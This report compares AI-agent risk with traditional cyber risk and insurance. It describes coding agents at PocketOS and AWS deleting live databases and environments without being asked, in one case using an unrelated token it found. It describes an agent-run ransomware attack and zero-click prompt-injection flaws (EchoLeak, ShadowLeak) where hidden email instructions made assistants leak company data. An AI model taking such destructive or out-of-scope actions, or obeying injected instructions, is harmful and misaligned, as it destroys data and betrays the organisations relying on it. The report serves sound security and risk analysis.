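# AI agent risk and traditional cyber risk: how they differ, and what security practice and insurance may need to change

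## How cyber risk is defined, tested and insured

Cyber risk is the danger that a company loses money because its computer systems stop working or its data is leaked, lost or stolen. Security staff try to prevent such incidents and contain those that still happen, and cyber insurers cover part of the losses. Both professions developed mainly around break-ins by outsiders, but AI agents can cause losses without one. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools such as software interfaces, browsers or payment systems to change things outside itself. A company that gives an agent a login puts a program inside its own network that can delete records or send money.

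Munich Re, which insures other insurers, puts the worldwide cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025 and expects it to reach roughly $28 billion by 2030, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (August 2026). That would be growth of about 13% a year. S&P Global gives the same figures as premiums, which are what customers pay for cover. North America accounts for about two-thirds of the total. Prices have fallen for four years in a row, including by roughly 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, according to Swiss Re figures in Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads*. Insurers are therefore working out what to do about agents while competing hard for customers.

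### An ordinary ransomware attack

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can sell the victim the key needed to read them. The 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) is unusually well documented. M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, answered MPs' questions about it in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), and the company's accounts later quantified the damage.

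The break-in at M&S came on 17 April, though the insurer had nothing to pay at that stage. The attacker impersonated a specific person, using that person's details, and got in partly through another company. Security tools at this stage check who is signing in by requiring a second proof of identity besides the password and flagging logins from unfamiliar devices or countries. M&S had such controls, but Norman pointed out that 50,000 people work on its systems and that an attacker may need to be lucky with only one of them.

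Next, intruders use stolen credentials to spread. A credential is a secret string, such as a password or an API token, that gives any person or program holding it certain rights on a system. Monitoring software looks for unusual activity, such as an account opening systems it has never used or copying large amounts of data. The standard defences are least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its current task needs, and barriers between systems. Norman conceded that a mixture of old and new technology had made M&S's systems hard to separate in this way. The company noticed the intruders on 19 April, two days after they got in. Once an intrusion is discovered, a cyber policy typically pays for forensic investigators and lawyers, and for notifying people whose data has leaked.

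Encryption usually follows the theft of data. In July 2025 the FBI and partner agencies in several countries updated an advisory on Scattered Spider, a criminal group that targets company IT help desks, steals data for extortion and encrypts its victims' systems. According to the copy published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the group had recently begun to use DragonForce ransomware. Norman believed an operation of the same name was involved in the M&S attack. Detection tools check for thousands of files changing at once and for tampering with backups. Insurance policies commonly cover both a ransom payment and the cost of restoring systems. M&S first heard from its attackers about a week after the break-in. Norman would not tell MPs whether the company paid a ransom, but he asked what a business gains by paying if it has to rebuild its systems anyway.

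Part of the outage came from M&S shutting down its own systems to stop the intruders. More than half of its systems were never affected, but Insurance Journal (2025) reported that M&S could not take online clothing orders for nearly two months or offer click and collect for nearly four. Norman estimated that each week without online trading cost about £10 million in profit. Business interruption cover replaces income lost while systems are down, and Reuters describes it as commonly the largest component of a claim.

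Marks and Spencer's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) reports incident costs of £131.3 million, including £109.3 million for restoring systems, with most of the rest spent on legal and other professional help. Insurers paid £100.0 million. Norman had told MPs to expect about £300 million in lost profit before any recoveries, so the company bore most of the loss itself despite having what he called extensive cover.

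### What a penetration test does

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find weaknesses an attacker could use. The company and the testers first agree which systems may be tested and which methods are forbidden. The testers then follow much the same steps as the M&S intruders. They look for outdated software that faces the internet, try weak or reused passwords, perhaps ring the help desk pretending to be an employee, and see what they can reach with one stolen login. They give the company a list of weaknesses ranked by seriousness, the company fixes what it can, and the testers may return to check the fixes.

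The method assumes that the danger comes from someone who should have no access, or less access than they have. It also assumes that a weakness remains until someone fixes it, so one successful attempt is enough to show that it exists. For example, a default password that works on Monday will still work on Tuesday unless someone changes it. Both assumptions hold well for servers and door locks.

### What a cyber policy pays for, and when

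Four terms determine most of what a policyholder can recover. The trigger is the event, as defined in the policy, that must happen before the insurer has to pay. An exclusion is a cause or type of loss that the policy doesn't cover, even if the trigger has occurred. The retention is the first part of any loss, which the policyholder pays. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose a company has a retention of £10 million and a limit of £100 million above it. On a covered loss of £60 million, the insurer pays £50 million. On a covered loss of £300 million, the insurer pays £100 million and the company bears the other £200 million.

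M&S had changed its insurance a year before the attack. Its general counsel, Nick Folland, told MPs that the company had found it was "insuring for the trivia", so it took on the first layer of loss itself and bought cover for the worst case. Norman said it had also doubled its cover. The £100.0 million is a round figure, which suggests that the loss reached the policy's limit, although M&S had not disclosed the policy's details.

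Insurers also separate first-party loss from third-party loss. First-party loss is damage to the policyholder itself, such as the lost sales at M&S. Third-party loss consists of claims that others bring against the policyholder, such as a lawsuit by customers whose data leaked. First-party claims make up 62% of the claims Munich Re actively manages, according to its *Cyber insurance* review of risks and trends for 2026.

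The trigger matters most for agents. A common one is a security failure, which typically means unauthorised access, malicious code or a denial-of-service attack (flooding a system with traffic until it stops responding). Some policies add a wider trigger, system failure, which covers unplanned outages not caused by an attack. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (August 2026) warns that definitions vary considerably between policies.

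Cyber insurance can cover insider theft and accidents as well as attacks by outside hackers. Data theft by an employee, who usually has a valid login, is one of the standard events considered in policies, according to Reuters. The BIS, an institution owned by central banks, lists technical malfunction and human error among the causes of cyber incidents, alongside attacks from inside and outside. Munich Re's claims data show about three malicious loss events for every non-malicious one, with a higher share of non-malicious events at mid-sized and large companies. Human error and flawed software cause many of the non-malicious events, which Munich Re considers insurable in most cases.

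Munich Re describes broader cover than Zhu (2026) does in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, a study of the emerging market by an engineer at New York University. Zhu finds that cyber policies usually require a security breach, a privacy or media claim, or something similar, and that an AI system that simply performs badly may fall outside the core cover. The two descriptions are compatible because system failure cover is an addition that only some companies buy. But both leave it unclear how cover applies to an agent with broad permissions. The thieving employee had a login but no permission to steal, so the theft is easy to call "unauthorised". An agent told to repair a network may have permission for nearly every step it takes, including the one that does the damage, and insurers and policyholders already disagree over which triggers such a loss would meet.

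### From information risk to action risk

Zhu starts from a definition associated with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which treats the ability to make lasting changes outside the system as the defining feature of an agent. Zhu uses this definition to distinguish two kinds of risk for insurers. Information risk arises when an AI system produces an output, such as a wrong answer, that a person then relies on. Action risk arises when the system carries out a decision itself and can directly cause an insured loss. For example, a chatbot that misstates a refund policy creates information risk, and if it can also issue refunds, it creates action risk as well.

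Zhu sets out five levels, in rising order of autonomy and reach:

1. Assistive systems, such as chatbots and coding assistants, produce text or code but cannot act beyond the conversation.
2. Tool-enabled copilots can look things up and prepare actions, while a person approves anything that matters.
3. Autonomous digital agents browse websites, carry out transactions, change files and contact outsiders.
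4. Multi-agent systems consist of several agents that share out tasks and pursue a larger goal together.
5. Cyber-physical agents act on the physical world through robots, vehicles, industrial controls or medical devices.

For insurance, the boundary that matters is between the second level and the third, where a person stops approving each important step. Zhu argues that an underwriter (the person who decides whether an insurer offers cover and at what price) learns little from hearing that a company "uses AI". The useful facts are what authority the company has delegated, which systems the agent is allowed to change and what approvals it needs first. A model that poses a modest risk as a drafting aid can pose a serious one inside a payment system.

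This seems right, but the ladder combines at least three things: how much human approval remains, how many agents are at work, and whether they can touch physical objects. A team of agents that only drafts reports sits on the fourth level, yet it is surely less dangerous than a single third-level agent with permission to delete a customer database. There is also little claims data to test the ranking against, and Zhu names the lack of a mature set of insured losses from agents as the most important limitation of the work. The levels are best used as a prompt to ask about permissions, and are a poor basis for setting premiums.

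### Four situations

Losses that involve AI agents fall into four situations, which differ in who directs the agent and who suffers:

- An outsider attacks a company using AI. The agent belongs to the attacker.
- A company's own agent causes harm with nobody steering it, as when a coding agent deleted data at the software company PocketOS.
- An outsider steers the company's agent, for example by planting instructions in something the agent reads, and never has to break in.
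- The company's agent harms someone else, who may then hold the company responsible.

These risks can overlap. An agent that damages another firm's systems may have gone wrong by itself or followed an outsider's instructions, and which of these happened will affect both the technical repair and the legal argument. Only an attack by an outsider using AI fits easily into the traditional idea of cyber risk. A case from the summer of 2026 shows how closely such an attack fits.

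### Ransomware run by an agent

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), published on 1 July 2026 by the cloud security software company Sysdig, describes what Sysdig assesses to be the first documented ransomware operation that an AI model drove from end to end. The agent got in through an internet-facing copy of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, which had a known flaw that let strangers run commands without logging in. It collected passwords and keys there, but its real target was a separate database server in live use, which it reached with an administrator's login of unknown origin. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases.

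The extortion made no business sense, because the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The agent generated an encryption key, displayed it once and neither stored it nor sent it anywhere. The agent also claimed in its notes that it had copied the data elsewhere before deleting it, but Sysdig found nothing to confirm this.

The evidence suggests that an AI model was in charge. Clark points to more than 600 separate pieces of code in a short period, many with plain-English comments on why each step was worthwhile. When a login failed, the agent sent a working fix for the specific fault 31 seconds later. It also reacted to text planted in its path in a way that required understanding the text. An ordinary script can run fast and a skilled person can diagnose an error, but the combination of speed and diagnosis is hard to explain without a language model.

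"End to end" describes only how the attack was carried out. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (July 2026), Clark said that a human had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. Sysdig's evidence of the damage is also indirect. Its references to planted text and captured files suggest that the Langflow machine was a decoy, and it reconstructed events on the database server from the commands it had recorded. Neither the victim's name nor a figure for the loss is public. Calling the case the "first" is Sysdig's own judgement, and the company has an interest in the subject. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reported on 20 July that the operator had returned with purpose-built ransomware aimed at trained AI models.

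Clark says none of the agent's individual techniques was new. The agent exploited a published flaw, a default signing key that the owner had apparently never changed, and a database whose administrator account was open to the internet. A competent penetration test should have caught all three.

The insurance position is also familiar. An intruder gained access and destroyed data, which meets the usual definition of a security failure whether a person or a program issued the commands. In *Agentic AI and the law*, Artzt and deVadoss consider which parts of a policy would apply. Cover for ransom payments would be useless because there was no decryption key to buy, so the victim would rely more on first-party cover for lost data and business interruption. The intrusion could also bring third-party claims, whether or not anyone took the data. This is commentary, and no insurer has published a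 decision on such a claim, but the reasoning looks sound. Serene Davis, global head of cyber at the insurer QBE, told Reuters that her company treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", which is a fair description for attacks by outsiders.

AI agents may increase the number of attacks. Clark argues that anyone who can pay to run an agent no longer needs the skill that a ransomware operation used to require, and Munich Re expects agents to increase the frequency of attacks more than their severity in the near term. Insurers can raise premiums to cover a steady rise in separate claims, but Artzt and deVadoss worry that one cheap attack could simultaneously hit thousands of companies that share an unrepaired flaw.

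## PocketOS and AWS: outages involving a company's own coding agent

The agent in the JADEPUFFER attack belonged to a criminal, but coding agents that companies run themselves have also deleted databases and live systems, using valid credentials and with no attacker involved. In April 2026, one deleted the records of PocketOS, a small software company. In December 2025, another was making changes at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, when an AWS service stopped working. The PocketOS case is better documented because the company and its hosting supplier both published accounts and agree on most of the events. The main account of the AWS outage comes from anonymous employees, and Amazon rejects their explanation.

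### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. Its live database disappeared on the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, posted a long account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, soon published its own version, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

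According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login did not match what the system expected. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database's files on Railway.

The agent needed a credential with permission to delete, and it found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services, and he says he did not know it could also delete data. Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the token gave access to everything in the account.

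The two sides disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane claims that every Railway token carries full rights. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered narrower tokens, including some limited to a single environment within a single project, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make this choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the deletion. But none of the ordinary tokens that Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of operation, such as changing web addresses, which was all that Crane wanted.

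The agent then sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The API deleted the volume immediately and without confirmation, whereas a deletion made on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Crane says it took nine seconds. The volume held live customer data, and neither account explains how the agent picked it. The deletion also erased the recent backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

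### The weekend and the recovery

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, and Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored the old backup, so its customers could work, but three months of records were missing. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's payment processor was still billing newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

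Many reports stop at this point. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Jacobs (2026) treats the three months of records as permanently lost. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

Railway recovered the data, and Crane announced this on Monday 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the announcement and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data again. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy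 Railway used. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay as website deletions.

The 30-hour figure is how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post, not a measured outage, and his customers were already running on the old backup by then. The recent records were missing for about three days. Nobody has published a cost. Any estimate should depend heavily on the recovery, since losing three months of bookings permanently is far worse than losing them for a weekend. But the records came back on Monday, too late for any rental desk that had needed them on Saturday.

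### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. In its reply, which he calls a confession, the agent wrote "I violated every principle I was given". It also claimed to have guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, without checking or reading Railway's documentation. Much of the press coverage repeated the reply at length.

The agent's reply is poor evidence of why it acted. A language model answers such a question by generating text that fits the conversation, which here presumably included the agent's rules, the deletion command and an upset user's request for an explanation. An apologetic list of broken rules is a likely answer in that setting, whatever caused the agent to issue the command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to treat the details with caution because some of them came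 from the chatbot.

Parts of the agent's reply can be checked. Crane says the rules the agent mentions match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. But the agent's fullest quotation is of a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. The agent arguably violated the rule's intent but not its wording, so its admission is less exact than it sounds.

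The agent's confession isn't enough to establish whether it really mistook live storage for test storage, and the answer affects how to prevent a repeat. If it confused the two, clearer labels might help. If it would have deleted anything that was blocking its task, labels would do little and only tighter permissions would work.

Railway's account doesn't settle it either. Abdelwahab writes that the agent considered deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated, but Railway received only the command and presumably never saw the agent's session. The staging task, the credential mismatch and the purpose of the token therefore depend on Crane's account. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

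Crane's account is detailed, and Railway's account confirms the central events, but Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote his and had reason to stress his suppliers' mistakes. He blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, but not PocketOS, which had left a powerful, long-lived token in a file that the agent could read.

### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported on the outage in February 2026, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises its account. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment",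 and the outage lasted 13 hours.

Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role that granted the wrong permissions. It argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same outage. It added that the event affected none of its core services and that no customer had asked about it.

The two accounts overlap more than the tone of Amazon's rebuttal suggests. Amazon has not denied that Kiro made the change. According to The Decoder, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". It describes the interruption as brief but gives no alternative to the 13-hour figure. Amazon disputes the cause, but the two explanations are compatible, because the outage required both an agent that chose to delete the environment and permissions that let it do so.

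The Financial Times reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that this event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company. The newspaper and Amazon therefore agree on only one AWS outage.

Amazon's argument is strongest on permissions, because an account that can delete a live system is dangerous whoever uses it. AWS had a far worse outage in 2017 that involved no AI agent. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) reported that a typo at its Northern Virginia data centre disrupted numerous companies. If Amazon had banned Kiro in December and left the role as it was, an engineer could still have deleted the same environment. Correcting the role protects against deletion by either an agent or an engineer.

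Permissions determine how much damage is possible, but this defence overlooks how likely the damage is, which depends on the behaviour of whoever holds the permissions. An experienced engineer would seldom start fixing a live service by deleting it, even with permission to do so. The newspaper's sources also said that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave them the same permissions, according to The Decoder. AWS would normally have required a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers involved did not need that approval. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If this account is right, AWS had dropped a check designed for human mistakes as it began letting software make the decisions.

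The Decoder also finds it awkward for Amazon that the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only after the outage. This point is less persuasive, because a company that sincerely blamed one of its engineers would introduce peer review too.

Amazon told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its rebuttal contains no figures. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites a study by CodeRabbit, a code review company, of 470 open-source code changes. The study found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human code, but it is only loosely relevant because a bug in new code differs from a decision to delete a live system. Nolan also describes internal Amazon documents about a series of later outages on its shopping website and app. An early version listed "Gen-AI assisted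 changes" as a factor, but someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it. The documents suggest that some people at Amazon suspected a pattern, but they contain no information about what happened in December.

Amazon's other defence is that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless the user changes its settings. But Kiro's current *Autopilot* page describes a default mode in which the agent edits files and runs commands without asking for approval at each step. Kiro's *Privacy and security* adds that commands need approval by default, although users can keep a list of trusted commands and can trust all commands by entering a single asterisk. Amazon updated both pages months after the outage, so the settings in December may have been different. If commands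 did need approval then, an engineer probably approved the deletion or had waived the check beforehand.

Amazon could fairly call either of those a user error. But human approval works as a check only if people read what they are approving. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues rely on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether".

### Three meanings of "authorised"

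Reports on both cases use "unauthorised" loosely. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), another AI-generated summary, describes Kiro's changes as unauthorised, whereas Amazon says the role allowed too much. A news report republished in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) calls the PocketOS deletion an "unauthorized API call", while Abdelwahab writes that the request was authenticated. Each description is defensible, because "authorised" can mean that the system accepts the credential, that the task calls for the action, or that the company would have approved it.

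Suppose an accounts clerk has a login that can pay any invoice, and her manager asks her to pay the bills for March. If she pays one from April, the payment system allows it, but her task didn't call for it. If she pays a forged bill dated March, she has stayed within her task, but the company would have refused to pay if it had known.

| Meaning of "authorised" | PocketOS | AWS Cost Explorer |
|---|---|---|
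| The system accepts the credential | Yes. Railway accepted the token and carried out the command. | Yes. The role allowed the change, although Amazon had not intended it to be so broad. |
| The task calls for the action | No. On Crane's account, the agent had a routine staging task that didn't involve deleting anything. | Arguably. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and rebuilding an environment can be a legitimate repair. |
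| The company would have approved it | No. | Probably not, although the engineer may have approved it. |

PocketOS is the clearer case. The credential was valid but nothing else about the agent's command was in order, and Railway's API checked only the credential. The API handled the command as it would have handled one from a developer or an automated job, because nothing in the command showed what task the agent had been given or whether Crane would have approved.

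The AWS case is harder, partly because it isn't clear whose approval counts as Amazon's. An engineer who lets an agent repair a service is acting for Amazon and may have approved the deletion on its behalf. But AWS normally expected a second person to approve such changes, and it has since made that compulsory for live systems. It would be odd to say that Amazon approved an action its usual procedure was meant to catch. Yet Amazon can hardly call the change an intrusion when its own engineer started the work and its own role permitted it. An insurer and a policyholder could therefore interpret "unauthorised access" differently and each have a reasonable case.

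### Employees, insiders and scripts

Companies already know how to deal with staff who make mistakes, staff who intend harm and software that goes wrong. An agent resembles all of these in some ways, so some of the existing defences should work on it.

Amazon implicitly compares an agent to a careless employee, who also has a valid login and means no harm. Abdelwahab thinks agents are worse because people know why they are running a command, understand that live and test systems differ, and stop to ask for help after a mistake, while an agent tends to keep going. This is a hosting company's impression of its users, not a measurement. People also confuse live and test systems, and Crane's post doesn't describe the agent doing further damage after the deletion.

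The PocketOS timeline gives firmer reasons to doubt the comparison. Nine seconds is too short for a colleague to notice and step in. When its login failed on a test system, the agent also searched unrelated files for a token and used it to delete a storage volume, which few careless employees would do. An employee would usually ask for a new login, and would know that doing what the agent did could get them fired. PocketOS could give the agent written rules but could not back them with the threat of dismissal, and reprimanding it afterwards achieves nothing unless someone also changes its instructions, its permissions or the model.

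Amazon did not say in its rebuttal whether an engineer saw the deletion and agreed to it, so it is unclear how well the comparison fits AWS. If an engineer did agree, the outage was largely an ordinary human mistake made on bad advice from a tool. The case is closer to PocketOS if the agent acted alone.

A malicious insider is a better match for how the PocketOS deletion looked from outside. A developer bent on sabotage could have sent Railway the same command with the same token, so controls that limit the damage any one trusted person can do are useful against agents too. Companies also watch for employees who have grievances or who copy files shortly before resigning, and they count on the fear of prosecution to deter most of the rest. These controls aren't useful against agents because they depend on motive. Crane and Railway both present the deletion as an attempt to get the assigned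 work done, and neither suggests that the agent had anything to gain. The agent made no reported attempt to hide the deletion and described it when asked.

A faulty script can act as fast as an agent and, like an agent, can't be deterred by punishment. The comparison fits well with an accident that Nolan describes. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website. A small setup mistake on his new laptop left the agent with wrong information about which systems were live. The agent was supposed to remove duplicates, but it deleted the site's network, services and database. An ordinary clean-up script could easily have done the same with that information. Grigorev recovered his data with help from AWS. He later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the safety checks by letting it both make the changes and carry them out.

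The PocketOS agent behaved less like a script. A script that met a credential mismatch would normally have stopped with an error message, but the agent found another credential and composed a deletion command that nobody at PocketOS had written. An engineer can read a script before running it, try it on a test system and expect it to do the same thing the next day. Nobody could have reviewed the agent's command beforehand, because the agent composed it only after running into the mismatch.

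## EchoLeak: an outsider's email steers a company's assistant

No outsider tried to cause harm in the PocketOS deletion or the AWS outage. EchoLeak, by contrast, is a flaw that an outsider could exploit in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, showed that a stranger could email a Copilot user and get the assistant to send company data out, without stealing a password or breaking into anything. In this technique, called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them as if its user had given them.

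### How the data could leave

On 11 June 2025, Goldman (2025) described the attack in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, with the help of Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder. The attack started with an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions for Copilot. The recipient didn't have to click on anything, because Copilot scans a user's email in the background. Copilot read the message, searched internal files for sensitive data and put what it found into a web request that the attacker could observe. It also hid the source of its instructions, so the user could not trace what had happened.

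The attacker could potentially reach everything that Copilot could read, which according to Cybersecurity Dive included chat histories, Teams conversations and documents in Microsoft's online storage. Copilot was allowed to read this material for its user, but nobody at the company had wanted it sent outside. Gruss said the default settings had left most organisations open to the attack until shortly before Aim published it.

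The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows two severity scores on the standard ten-point scale, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores are based on an attack that works over a network, needs no login or action by the user, and could seriously compromise confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also judged that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component and that an attacker could alter some data. Neither score measures whether anyone used the flaw.

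Aim reported the problem in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. It finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain an unfamiliar kind of flaw to them. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install and had to rely on Microsoft to fix the flaw.

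There is no known victim. Microsoft says it fixed the flaw before any customers were affected, and Gruss had no evidence that anyone had targeted customers. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. Microsoft is best placed to check for attacks because it runs the service, but it has an interest in finding none.

A victim might struggle to notice this kind of theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can search a user's Gmail account and the web. Again, the attacker hid instructions in an email. OpenAI's servers sent out the stolen data, so the victim's browser and the security software on company computers might have recorded nothing. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August 2025. Neither attack has any publicly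 known victims, so both are best treated as demonstrated weaknesses.

### An attacker without a break-in

The intruders at Marks and Spencer had to impersonate someone and then spread through the company's systems, and both steps gave security staff something to look for. An EchoLeak attacker would only have had to send an email, which any stranger may do. Copilot would then have found and leaked the data, using access that the target company had given it.

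In that respect EchoLeak resembles PocketOS, where an agent also used a working credential to do something the company would never have approved. But the PocketOS agent had no reason to choose the most damaging target, and no one stood to gain from the deletion. An attacker can go after the most valuable data, try again after a failure and use the same trick on many companies. The frequency of such losses should therefore depend on what criminals find profitable, as it does with ransomware, even though they occur through a legitimate account.

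This combination is awkward for insurers as well as security staff. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, give prompt injection as an example of an attack for which policy wording is contested, because a cyber policy may require "unauthorized access to a Computer System".

Computer security has an older name for the underlying problem, the "confused deputy". Someone with limited rights tricks a program with extensive rights into using those rights on their behalf. Suppose a law firm's clerk, who has a key to the archive, receives a note in the post asking for a client's file. If the clerk sends the file to the address given, the person who wrote the note gets it without having a key or entering the building.

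The firm can tell its clerk to check who is asking, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone can make a language model do this reliably. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), he calls such models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an injection could do as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. For a company deciding how much authority to delegate, that assumption is a more useful starting point than an estimate of how susceptible the model is to injection.

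### The three ingredients of a theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simple test for whether an agent could leak data like this. Simon Willison is the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". An agent is in danger if it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
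- a way to send information out.

Copilot had all three, as Willison pointed out in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025). It could read company files, receive email from strangers and make web requests. Removing any one of these would have prevented the theft. He lists more than a dozen other products where researchers had found the same weakness, including ones from Google, Slack and GitHub. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

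That is hard to do, because an agent can leak data just by loading an image from an attacker's website. The address it requests can contain the stolen text, as can a link that the user later clicks. Companies also increasingly connect agents to tools from several suppliers, and one tool may let in a stranger's text while another opens private files. No single supplier can then notice the combination or fix it.

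Willison's test is about data theft, so passing it doesn't make an agent safe. If an agent reads outside email and can delete a database or make payments, an attacker could email it instructions that cause a serious loss, even if it has no access to private data and no way to send data out.

Many suppliers sell filters that try to spot malicious instructions before an agent reads them. Willison is deeply suspicious of these products and considers catching 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security. A filter that misses one attack in 20 would stop most careless attempts, but an attacker can easily send 20 different versions. On average, one would get through if each had an independent one-in-20 chance. David C similarly objects to filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

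### Why the database repair does not work

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is the language that programs use to give databases commands. Suppose a website lets visitors search by customer name and pastes whatever they type into its SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name may be able to read or change the whole database.

Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program gives the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database treats the text in the slot as a name to search for, even if it looks like a command.

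A language model has no equivalent slot. It receives the user's request, the company's rules and a stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens (fragments of text), and predicts what comes next. Developers can put markers around the email or train the model to ignore instructions in it. David C thinks these methods are worth using because they make attacks harder. But they only influence the model's prediction, whereas a parameterised query determines what the database can do.

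David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, although he and Willison agree on the cause. He worries that experienced web developers will expect a similarly complete fix. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and the attacks peaked around 2010, after many companies had built unprotected websites. Better tools have since made the attacks rare. He fears that companies are now adding AI to their software in the same way, and that a complete fix is less likely this time.

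He does recommend one blunt rule, which came out of a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, Copilot could not have searched company files while handling a stranger's email, and EchoLeak would have failed. But it also could not have used an internal price list to draft a reply to a customer, which is the sort of job companies buy assistants to do.

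### FIDES: keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A less drastic approach is to let an agent use untrusted text without letting that text decide what the agent does. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that works this way. It labels every piece of data with whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Anything produced from labelled data inherits the stricter labels, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

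Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. An ordinary agent reads the emails before deciding what to do next, so hidden instructions in one of them could change the recipient. In FIDES, the language model that plans the work gets placeholders instead of the emails, rather like the slots in a parameterised query. It passes the placeholders to a second model, which writes the summary but has no tools, so it can't send anything. FIDES hides the summary behind another placeholder, and the planning model submits a request to send it to the colleague. An ordinary program then checks the labels against the company's policy and allows the message because no untrusted text influenced the choice of action or recipient.

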